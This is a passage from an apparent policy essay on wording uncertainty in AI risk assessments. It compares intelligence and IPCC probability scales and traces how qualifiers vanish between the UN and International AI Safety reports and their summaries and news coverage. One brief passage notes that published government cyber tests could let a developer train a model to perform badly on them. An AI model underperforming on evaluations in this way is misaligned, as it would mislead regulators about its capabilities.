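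Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied words to numbers. Their first version had 11 grades, but they soon decided these were finer than the evidence could support and cut them to five. They also ruled that analysts should use "possible" only for something important whose odds they could not estimate, and should never strengthen it with words like "serious" or "distinct".

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the chart gave language a bogus precision. They also argued, and Kent admitted, that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully the analyst chose the word. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey from the same period, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

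### Current intelligence scales

American and British intelligence analysts now use official scales with seven bands each. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

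Both systems treat confidence separately from likelihood. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low based on the information they had, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. American analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

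### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also has one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. Its rules come from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate scientific agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings together determine what the authors can report:

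| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or a probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
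| **Low agreement** | The two ratings only | No specific rule | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |

Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It rises with both evidence and agreement, but no formula converts a combination of the two into a level. Earlier guidance attached numbers to these levels. Mastrandrea and colleagues removed the numbers and told authors that confidence should not be read as a probability.

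The IPCC uses seven main terms for likelihood, and the table below compares them with the intelligence scales. Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (over 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). If they know enough to give a precise range, they should give that instead of a term. They should not write "about as likely as not" to mean they don't know.

| Rough meaning | Kent's chart | United States | United Kingdom | IPCC |
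|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain | Almost certain, 87–99% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |
| Strongly expected | – | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Expected | Probable, 63–87% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Near even | Chances about even, 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
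| Not expected | Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Strongly doubted | – | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Nearly ruled out | Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |

Terms for probability can mean different things to different institutions. An American analyst may call a 45% chance "unlikely", while in an IPCC report it would be "about as likely as not". In the staff survey behind Anthropic's claim about automated research, "unlikely" covered anything below 50%. If a panel put the chance of a serious AI-enabled attack at 7%, an American analyst and a climate scientist would both write "very unlikely". A British analyst would have no term for it, because 7% falls in the gap between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely".

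The IPCC's bands overlap, so something "very likely" is also "likely". The British bands have gaps between them, which saves analysts from arguing over whether a chance is 19% or 21%. A term on either scale may be too broad for a particular decision. A government that would require safeguards at a 5% chance cannot tell from the IPCC's "very unlikely" whether to act, because the term covers both 1% and 9%.

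The systems also differ on whether to give a likelihood when the evidence is weak. Mastrandrea and colleagues generally reserve likelihoods of events for findings held with high or very high confidence. Intelligence analysts can give a likelihood with low confidence if they explain why. The intelligence practice suits AI better, since most evidence on AI risk would not justify high confidence and governments still have to decide what to do.

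### What AI assessments do

The United Nations panel's report of July 2026 has no confidence scale. The panel expresses much of its uncertainty with the words "may" and "could", which cover very different cases. It writes that AI-assisted screening of scientific literature "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" in some research settings, which is an uncertain measurement of something that has already happened. It also writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is a prediction with no stated probability.

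Kent would have accepted "may" in the second case if the panel could not estimate the odds and used the word only in such cases. The British guidance is stricter and gives "Y might happen" as an example of a phrase that implies a judgement without making it clear.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses ordinary words such as "likely", "plausible" and "uncertain", and often reports that experts disagree. Its executive summary and introduction don't set out a confidence scale. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), also used ordinary words and reported disagreement. Some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely". Readers can't tell how many experts held each view or what odds they would give.

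The 2026 edition added two more specific ways of describing the future. The first is a set of four scenarios for AI in 2030, developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with substantial human support and unreliable results | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
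| Progress slows | Work as a useful assistant on longer computer tasks, without robust ability to learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month, with people setting the direction | The steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks, including work towards broad strategic goals | DNA sequencing, which sped up as new methods arrived |

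Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but give none a probability, explaining that experts have little consensus on which is most likely. The scenarios are useful for checking whether a policy would still work if progress were much slower or faster than expected. But a government deciding whether to spend heavily on preparing for the fourth would need some idea of how likely it is. A reader with no other information may treat the four as equally likely, which Bengio and colleagues never claimed.

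The second addition is a set of forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects numerical predictions from experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in general forecasting). One question was whether, within the next few years, AI might progress as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI would outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month.

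These figures give a policymaker much more information than the phrase "some experts expect". A government that would prepare for such a jump if its chance were at least 10% would act on the experts' median but not on the superforecasters'. The conditional figure shows what development to watch for. Forecasts of this kind can also be scored later to find out which group was better calibrated.

#### The wording of risk reports

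Uncertainty is harder to word clearly in developers' risk reports because the outcomes are rarer and worse. Readers have to guess the upper and lower limits of "very low but not negligible". "Risk" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the chance of harm or the chance combined with the severity. Someone might reasonably call a 1% chance of a minor data leak a very low risk but would be alarmed by the same chance of a catastrophe.

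Borrowing an existing scale would only partly help. The lowest British band covers everything up to 5%, and the IPCC's lowest band covers everything up to 1%. Neither distinguishes one chance in 200 from one in a million, a difference that could determine whether a company should release a model. A scale for catastrophic AI risk would need several more bands below 1%. It would also need to state a period, such as a year, and whether the estimate covers one model or all the models in use.

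In 2025, companies used the phrase "could not rule out" about biological weapons. The phrase describes the evidence but gives almost no idea of how likely the danger is. An official might take it to mean either "probably dangerous" or "almost certainly safe, but nobody can prove it".

METR's reviews are closer to the intelligence agencies' practice because METR judges a developer's evidence separately from its conclusion. But the conclusion still uses "very low" without giving a number.

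### Rewriting one sentence

The version below makes the UN panel's warning about catastrophic outcomes clearer by stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. The figures are invented, and the italics mark what the rewriter has to decide.

> If safeguards keep improving more slowly than AI's capabilities, it is *very unlikely (1–10%)* that AI will play an essential part in an event that kills more than 10,000 people before the end of 2030. Confidence in this estimate is *low* because no such event has happened, the evidence comes from laboratory tests and smaller incidents, and some members put the chance as high as 30%.

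The original sentence settles none of the following:

1. **The outcome.** A threshold of 10,000 deaths leaves out the collapse of a banking system or a government's permanent loss of control over AI. Members who agree that AI may be "catastrophic" may have quite different events in mind.
2. **The date.** If the chance were 2% a year, it would be about 8% over four years and 18% over ten.
3. **The condition.** Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to judge the certainty of a cause separately from that of its effect. The reader also needs to know how likely it is that safeguards will keep lagging behind.
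4. **The likelihood.** Someone has to collect the members' estimates and decide how to turn them into a range. In this version the range leaves out the highest estimates, so the second sentence mentions them.
5. **The confidence.** The panel has to choose what the rating covers. Under the IPCC's rules, evidence this limited and agreement this low would allow neither a confidence level nor a percentage.

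The panel's members would have to make these decisions themselves, because the original doesn't contain the information an editor would need. They might discover, as Kent's board did, that they had agreed only on the wording. This would take time that a panel with a 120-day deadline may not have, but the panel could start with the five or six findings most likely to affect policy.

### What readers take from the words

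Much of the best evidence on how readers interpret expressions of uncertainty comes from climate science. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested 25 groups of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought the authors meant. Some could consult the IPCC's table defining its probability terms, while others saw each term's numerical range beside it in the sentence.

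People's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, with "very likely" taken as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Printing the numerical range beside the term brought estimates closer to the official meaning, and the pattern was similar across countries. A definition at the front of a report is therefore a weak remedy, since readers who could look up the table still did worse than those who saw the range beside the term.

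Another approach is to base scales of uncertainty terms on how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, measured what readers understood by various terms and built scales from the results. Readers understood these scales better than the official ones.

#### The authors' own readings

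The people who write IPCC reports do not all read the terms as the guidance defines them. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2018 survey of contributors to the panel's sixth assessment. Of the 346 people who opened the survey link, many skipped questions. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed the confidence guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. The figure for physical scientists is rough because only 16 answered. However, about half of the respondents in several other fields said they did not follow the guidance regularly.

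Kause and colleagues also asked contributors what range of probabilities they associated with "likely" and "very unlikely" when each was combined with medium or high confidence. The ranges were wider with medium confidence and only partly matched the official definitions. The contributors seem to have treated confidence as a measure of how precise the probability was. That is a sensible reading, but the IPCC defines "likely" as 66–100% whatever the confidence.

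The confidence label gives readers information they would struggle to work out for themselves. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) report a test in which three college-educated people without climate expertise read IPCC statements with the labels removed. They picked the right label out of four 36% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Three people are too few for a firm estimate, but the result suggests that a sentence's tone is a poor guide to the evidence behind it. Most of the language models tested on the same statements tended to overestimate the experts' confidence.

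#### Trust

Officials may worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this with 5,780 people in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on topics such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Some statements gave a numerical range, while others said in words that the figure was uncertain.

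In the experiments, people noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is a second reason to prefer a numerical range to a vague qualifier. However, the experiments concerned facts already measured, and readers may react differently to an uncertain forecast of a catastrophe.

#### Policymakers

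Numbers can mislead readers who ignore how uncertain they are. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville showed results from studies of development programmes to policymakers, aid practitioners and researchers, many of them recruited at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. The policymakers gave too little weight to how imprecise a result was, a bias the paper calls variance neglect. They also changed their minds more after good news than after bad news.

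Suppose an official expects a training scheme to raise incomes by 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A study then finds a rise of 20%. If the study's standard error is also 5 points, the official should raise the estimate halfway, to 15%. If the standard error is 15 points, the official should raise it only to 11%. An official with variance neglect would raise it by a similar amount in both cases.

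An AI assessment can prompt the same mistake. An official who remembered only that slightly fewer of the novices with AI finished in the 2025 trial might conclude that AI had made them worse at laboratory work. Reporting the wide interval around that result may not be enough. The assessment should also state what the interval means for the decision, for example that the trial could easily have missed a doubling in the share of novices who finished.

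#### How far these results apply to AI

None of these experiments tested officials reading AI risk reports. Officials very probably also differ in how they read the same words, since intelligence officers in the 1950s, IPCC authors and the public in many countries all did. Putting numbers beside the words probably helps them too, since the benefit doesn't depend on the subject being climate.

The size of the effects is less certain. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that readers may interpret a likelihood term differently when the consequences seem larger, so "very unlikely" might sound more probable when it describes human extinction than when it describes a power cut. Kause and colleagues report from earlier research that people also tend to interpret the terms in line with what they already believe, and views about AI risk are strongly divided. We can also learn little from the climate experiments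 about probabilities far below 1%, which matter most for catastrophic AI risk.

A government institute could fill part of this gap cheaply by giving 200 officials the same findings in three formats (words alone, words with a range, and words with a range and a confidence statement) and asking each for a probability and a decision.

### The case against calibrated scales

Critics say that fixed scales make guesses look more scientific than they are. The UK Government avoids giving single percentages in most intelligence judgements because readers could think they are more precise than they are. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* similarly complains that when the IPCC adds "high confidence" to a general statement, the phrase seems to mean no more than "we think that".

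False precision is a good objection to writing "7.2%" when nobody can tell 5% from 10%. It is a weaker objection to a range such as "between 1% and 10%", which is less precise but still gives readers far more information than "may". An author who writes "may" is still guessing, and the guess is harder to check.

*Confident, likely, or both* (Janzwood, 2020) reports that the IPCC had not updated its uncertainty framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it unevenly and that the differences between its scales were unclear. In interviews, some IPCC authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a separate judgement about how good a likelihood estimate was.

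American intelligence agencies have had similar trouble. In 2019, the National Intelligence University, which trains the agencies' staff, reviewed the history of confidence levels. It noted that the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which was badly wrong, gave confidence levels without explaining them. Official standards issued in 2007 required analysts to state their confidence but did not define it, so agencies adopted different criteria. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and readers learn very little from a rating that hardly ever changes.

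Some practitioners find the scales a nuisance. A former insider writing in The Cipher Brief describes debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the customer needed to know only that it was probable. The distinction may not matter in a quick email, but it matters more when a decision depends on a threshold, since 60% and 90% can then lead to different actions.

AI panels could reduce some of this inconsistency by giving every chapter's writers the same short guidance and having one editor check each use of the terms. More consistent ratings could still be wrong, which is also a problem with medicine's GRADE system. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, values the IPCC's terms because they let a panel record disagreement without forcing a consensus. But the IPCC uses those terms within a long process of meetings and reviews, and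 Bommasani knew of no established process for forming scientific consensus on AI policy. Adopting only the terms would be much easier, but they would be much less useful without such a process.

#### Confusing confidence with likelihood

The most serious objection to using separate scales for likelihood and confidence is that readers, and sometimes authors, mix them up. After senior American officials complained that confidence statements were confusing, the country's intelligence agencies began putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, first in some products and then under the 2015 standards. The National Intelligence University found that the confusion continued.

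Part of the difficulty is that likelihood and confidence are connected. The university gives an example with imaginary countries. An analyst can say that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and have moderate confidence in that judgement, but it makes no sense to say with low confidence that Sylvania will *almost certainly* invade, because nobody with weak evidence should be almost certain.

The same reasoning applies to very low risks. Suppose a developer has an argument that, if sound, puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), writing about the safety of physics experiments, showed why the chance that such an argument is wrong has to be part of the estimate:

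P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

If a developer estimates a risk at 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed and the risk is really 5%, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. That is six times the developer's figure, and most of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A regulator who reads that a risk is "very low" with "low confidence" should therefore ask whether the estimate already includes the developer's doubts, because if it doesn't, the risk is probably higher.

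### A probability with a rating of the knowledge behind it

Risk scientists have proposed reporting a probability together with a rating of the knowledge that supports it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work for AI. Assessors can give a range of probabilities when their knowledge doesn't justify a single figure. For example, an assessor who puts the chance that a model gives inaccurate information at 25–50% thinks this is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips, and no more likely than getting heads in one flip.

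The assessors then rate the knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. A common set of criteria, from Roger Flage and Terje Aven (2009), covers whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether there are enough reliable data, whether experts agree, and how well people understand the process. Knowledge is strong if it does well on all four and weak if it does badly on any.

The rating is separate from the quality of the assessment. A careful team with little data would report weak knowledge, but its assessment could still be better than one by a careless team with a lot of data. This separation matches the difference between evidence quality and evidential strength, and it keeps a developer from presenting a thorough process as proof of a firm conclusion.

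In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tested a format that gave the probability of a judgement as a percentage and confidence in the source material as a letter, according to the National Intelligence University. The agency later dropped the format, but some of its reports after that still gave numerical odds and took confidence in the evidence into account.

AI researchers often omit both parts. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of whether AI hiring tools are fair and found that only one of 21 common measures could express uncertainty as a probability. The studies reported results without any estimate of variability 75% of the time. Wilson and colleagues propose an AI Risk Report Card that would include these details, but nobody has yet tested whether readers understand it. Uncertainty is easier to estimate for hiring tools than for catastrophic risk, because researchers can run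 thousands of CVs through a tool and count the results.

The main weakness of the approach is that almost every estimate of catastrophic AI risk would rate as weak. There are few relevant data, experts disagree, and nobody fully understands how the models work. Any one of these would be enough for a weak rating under Flage and Aven's criteria. As with GRADE, the reasons for the rating would be more useful to a regulator than the rating itself, because the regulator would need another trial if data were lacking, but would need to find out what the experts disagree about if disagreement were the problem.

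A regulator can also use a range of probabilities to judge whether better evidence is worth waiting for. If safeguards are justified above a 5% probability and the assessors' range is 8–30%, the regulator can require them now, because the whole range is above that threshold. If the range is 1–20%, a further test could change the decision.

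## What is lost between the full assessment and the policymaker

Many officials will learn about an assessment of AI risk through a summary, press release, briefing or news story. Whoever writes these has to shorten a longer text, and may cut the words that limit a claim. Two claims from the UN panel's July 2026 report and one from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* show where this happens.

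### How fast AI is improving

The United Nations report charts METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. On the chart, the horizon doubled every 6.6 months at first and every 4.6 months from October 2024. In the executive summary, the panel cites "one study" as finding that the length of "certain software tasks" AI can accomplish has been doubling every four to seven months.

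That sentence keeps the main limits, but a reader of the summary could mistake the range for a margin of error and not realise that the rate has risen. On the chart, the yearly increase went from about 3.5 times to about six times.

The United Nations press release (2026) left out the figure. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the launch briefing, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that technical progress had been doubling every few months "according to some metrics". A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, reported that AI's "task complexity is doubling every four to seven months".

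| Qualifier | Chart in the report | Executive summary | Launch briefing | News story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks are mostly in software | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| The finding comes from one measure | Kept | Kept | Loosened to "some metrics" | Dropped |
| The two rates belong to different periods | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Longer tasks will follow only if the trend continues | No forecast | Kept | No forecast | Weakened to "potentially" |
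| The model succeeds half the time | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Reuters could have taken the word "complexity" from the panel's caption, which uses it to describe METR's measure. But a task's length and its complexity are different, since a simple, repetitive task can take a person all week.

The claim already lacked the 50% success rate before any journalist saw it. Without that figure, a reader may assume that AI completes these tasks reliably, even though the time horizon at an 80% success rate can be far shorter.

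### Biological misuse

The panel acknowledges in its chapter on evidence gaps that the extent of the biological risk is poorly understood. It leaves this out of the executive summary, where it warns that AI "may allow novice private actors" to do harm in fields including fraud, cybersecurity, disinformation and biotechnology.

Using a single "may" for the whole list hides large differences in the evidence. Elsewhere in the summary, the panel reports that criminals have already used AI in cyberattacks. In biology, by contrast, the largest public laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive.

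The press release does not mention biology. At the briefing, Bengio said companies were worried about biological risks, which is evidence of their concern but not of the size of the risk. Reuters wrote that AI "could be exploited for fraud, cyberattacks and biological threats".

The Reuters story kept the sense of "may" but dropped "novice". That word matters to policy because a model that helps novices adds new attackers, while one that helps experts makes existing attackers more effective. In the same sentence, Reuters presented cyberattacks as only a possibility, although the panel had called them documented, and left out the panel's doubt about another risk.

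Two less important claims also changed between the body of the panel's report and its summary:

- In the body, automated laboratories increased data throughput in materials research more than tenfold. In the summary, they increased "the speed of materials discovery" by that much, though ten times as much data need not mean ten times as many discoveries.
- In the body, roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. In the summary, the share is "over 60%", the starting year is 1945 and the United States is gone.

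### What the launch added

People presenting a report can also make it sound more certain than it is. In the UN press release, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill described the panel's findings about AI's unequal benefits as "independently verified". The panel had reviewed existing research, and much of the outside scrutiny of its own report was still to come.

At the briefing, co-chair Maria Ressa called the report the minimum that all the members agree on. The report's disclaimer describes weaker agreement, since no member is expected to endorse every point. Ressa also argued that the report understates members' concern, because 40 scientists who have to agree move towards the centre. She may be right, but outsiders cannot check without a record of the claims that members weakened or removed.

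The Reuters story opened with a warning that there are "no guarantees" AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which closely follows a quotation from Bengio in the press release. In the summary, the panel uses "no scientific guarantees" for a narrower risk, that AI agents might violate their instructions. Safety from an event can be guaranteed only if its chance is zero, so the Reuters warning would be equally true whether the chance of catastrophe were one in a million or one in two.

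### An AI agent and 77% of the flaws

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a contest in which AI systems searched software for security flaws. In the main text, Bengio and colleagues write that one system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted, as well as some that nobody had planted. But the box of key points at the start of the same section gives the figure as 77% of vulnerabilities "in real software", and the executive summary uses almost the same wording.

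The shorter version describes a result that nobody could have measured, because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. The organisers could calculate the share of flaws that a system found only because they knew how many they had planted.

The main text also appears to be wrong. It cites *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) by DARPA, the American defence research agency that ran the contest. According to DARPA, the seven finalists' systems together found 54 planted flaws. DARPA first put the number planted at 70, which gives 77%, and later corrected it to 63, which gives 86%. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research one finalist used, also describes 77% as the combined result. The share for any single system may have been much lower.

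The box adds that the result put the agent in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams, which is impossible because the final had seven teams. The ranking matches a different contest, AI vs. Humans, which had about 400 teams. *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that AI reached the top 5% there. Bengio and colleagues cite that paper in the same section, so the box probably combines results from two contests.

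Other writers repeated the ranking. The report's press release, carried by AAP, mentioned a top-5% place in a major cybersecurity competition. ComplexDiscovery (2026), a trade publication, restored the detail that the organisers had planted the flaws, but attributed the ranking to DARPA's final. Fattahi (2026), in a policy institute's summary titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote of "AI agents" in "competitions", although the ranking was for one agent in one contest.

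| Where the claim appears | Flaws found | Who found them | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 86% of planted flaws (77% before the correction) | Seven systems together | None |
| Main text of the report | 77% of planted flaws | One system | None |
| Box of key points | 77% of flaws in real software | One agent | Top 5% of over 400 teams |
| Executive summary | 77% of flaws in real software | One agent | None |
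| ComplexDiscovery | 77% of planted flaws | One agent | Top 5% of over 400 teams |
| Fattahi | Not given | "AI agents" | Top 5% in "competitions" |

An official who checked the summary against the main text would have found the word "introduced", which the summary left out, but would still have attributed the work of seven systems to one. To find that error, the official would have had to read the original source.

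DARPA's page also has figures that may be more useful to an official. The systems found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams spent about $152 per task.

News coverage is sometimes more careful than the official summary. TechInformed reported that AI systems still could not reliably carry out long attacks without human help. Bengio and colleagues make this point in the main text but leave it out of the executive summary's paragraph on cyberattacks.

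### Governments as editors

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, needs governments to approve its summary for policymakers. Government delegates go through it sentence by sentence, with the scientists present, and must reach consensus on each one. Neither AI panel needs governments to approve its summary.

Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts of the summaries with the final versions. Government review and approval usually made the summaries longer, by 17% to 53% in recent reports. In the one summary the researchers followed through every stage, its authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, largely for clarity and rigour. Changes at the meeting more often concerned policy relevance, extra examples and nuances in expert judgement. Several of the researchers had helped run IPCC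 assessments, so they were partly studying their own work.

They also found exceptions, with text shrinking when a subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree. The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the IPCC's 2014 chapter on international cooperation, wrote that governments had cut almost 75% of the summary's section on that subject because they had to remove any text that made one government uncomfortable. The evidence was still in the full report, but a minister who read only the summary would not have known what was missing.

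Line-by-line approval would give governments a stake in the findings, but it would probably do AI panels more harm than good, because it takes time and lets a government remove evidence about its own companies. The panels could copy a simpler IPCC practice and list, after each finding in the summary, the sections of the full report that support it. Neither AI panel's executive summary does this. If they did, an editor who had not written the text could check each sentence against its section, and the most important figures against the original source.

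### Evidence that officials never receive

Some evidence is missing before anyone writes a summary. The UN panel notes that, apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

The earlier example of Bayesian updating shows how much this choice can matter. One failed test lowered the chance that a model had a dangerous capability from 10% to 2.3%, which is correct if the regulator chose the test. If the developer instead runs five independent tests, each of which a capable model fails 20% of the time, and shares only one that the model failed, the regulator sees the same document. But a capable model would fail at least one of the five tests 67% of the time, so the chance that the model is capable drops only to about 7%.

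A regulator can reduce this problem by asking for a list of every test the developer ran, even if some results have to stay confidential.

#### When secrecy is justified

Some details could help an attacker. Bengio and colleagues note that research on whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons may produce information that is dangerous to publish, and that the research could also break national security laws or weapons treaties. Governments often classify the relevant data, especially data on what other states are doing with AI.

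Withholding details need not mislead readers. DARPA kept the details of the 18 real flaws secret while it informed the software's maintainers, but it published the number of flaws, the programming languages involved and the reason for the delay. Readers could judge how well the systems had performed without learning how to exploit the flaws.

A report misleads readers when it withholds material that would change their conclusions and gives no sign of the omission. A redaction statement is meant to prevent this. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that, except where noted, the four companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

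This is more useful than a page of blacked-out text, but it depends on METR's judgement of what was important. Some of the deleted details supported its main claims, so readers saw less of the evidence than METR did. A detail that hardly affects a conclusion about the whole industry could matter a great deal to a regulator investigating one company.

#### The American testing framework

In November 2026, the Trump administration refused to release information about its testing framework, and part of that information probably deserves protection. If the government published its exact cyber tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and results might reveal unfixed flaws.

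The government seems to have less reason to hide which models the framework covers, who sees the results and what kind of finding leads officials to intervene. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether a newly released model passed the government's tests, which would be some evidence of safety, or was never tested. The government could disclose that a standard exists while withholding the exact threshold, since publishing the number might tempt a developer to aim just below it.

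The government could publish a short notice for each model it tests, giving the version, the dates, the general subjects of the tests and whether officials asked for changes. An attacker would not learn how to use the model from this information.

### What officials do with the reports

It is easier to show that officials received a report than that they used it. The UN sent its panel's assessment to every government on the day of the launch. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* presents the findings on a government web page and names Australia's representative on the advisory panel. Neither fact shows that a report changed anyone's decision.

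A citation in a law is stronger evidence that a report reached policymakers. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, refers in its opening findings to the working group behind the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report therefore reached the people drafting the law, although they might have chosen the same rules without it.

Officials may not read past the summary of an assessment. Before the US Congress voted on the Iraq war in October 2002, its members could read a classified intelligence estimate of about 90 pages on Iraq's weapons programmes. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that, according to congressional aides, no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. AI reports are public, so more officials may read them in full, but a panel should not rely on that.

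### Remedies

#### Careful press releases

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 university press releases with the research behind them and the news stories that followed. When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Exaggerated press releases did not seem to get more coverage.

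The study was observational, so it does not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration. Still, it suggests that authors can improve news coverage considerably by correcting the press releases, which they control, and that they probably wouldn't lose publicity by doing so.

#### Confidence statements attached to claims

In experiments with climate reports, readers understood a probability term better when its numerical range was beside it. But those readers saw whole sentences, and a journalist or an aide may pass on only part of a sentence. Reuters, for example, reported the doubling rate but left out the words "certain software tasks", which were in the same sentence.

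A panel can reduce the risk of losing qualifiers by writing the short version itself. For the claim that task length is doubling, it might write, "On one set of software tasks, the length of task that AI completes half the time has doubled every four to seven months." An editor would then have to make a deliberate cut to remove "software" or "half the time."

#### Published dissent

Dissent helps only if it appears in the version people read. The classified estimate on Iraq included the State Department's disagreement about whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The public version omitted that disagreement and many qualifiers. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

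An AI panel that records dissent only in an appendix would run the same risk. For its few most important findings, it could state in the summary how many members disagreed and why.

#### Direct briefings

In a briefing, an official can ask for what the summary leaves out, such as how often a model succeeds at the tasks in METR's measure. The official can also describe the decision at hand, which no one can know when writing a report for every government.

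But speakers also drop qualifiers, as Bengio did when he changed "certain software tasks" to "technical progress". Close contact can also encourage groupthink, as it did between Britain's scientific advisers and ministers in early 2020. A briefing is safer if the official has the written findings and also hears from a panel member who disagreed with them.
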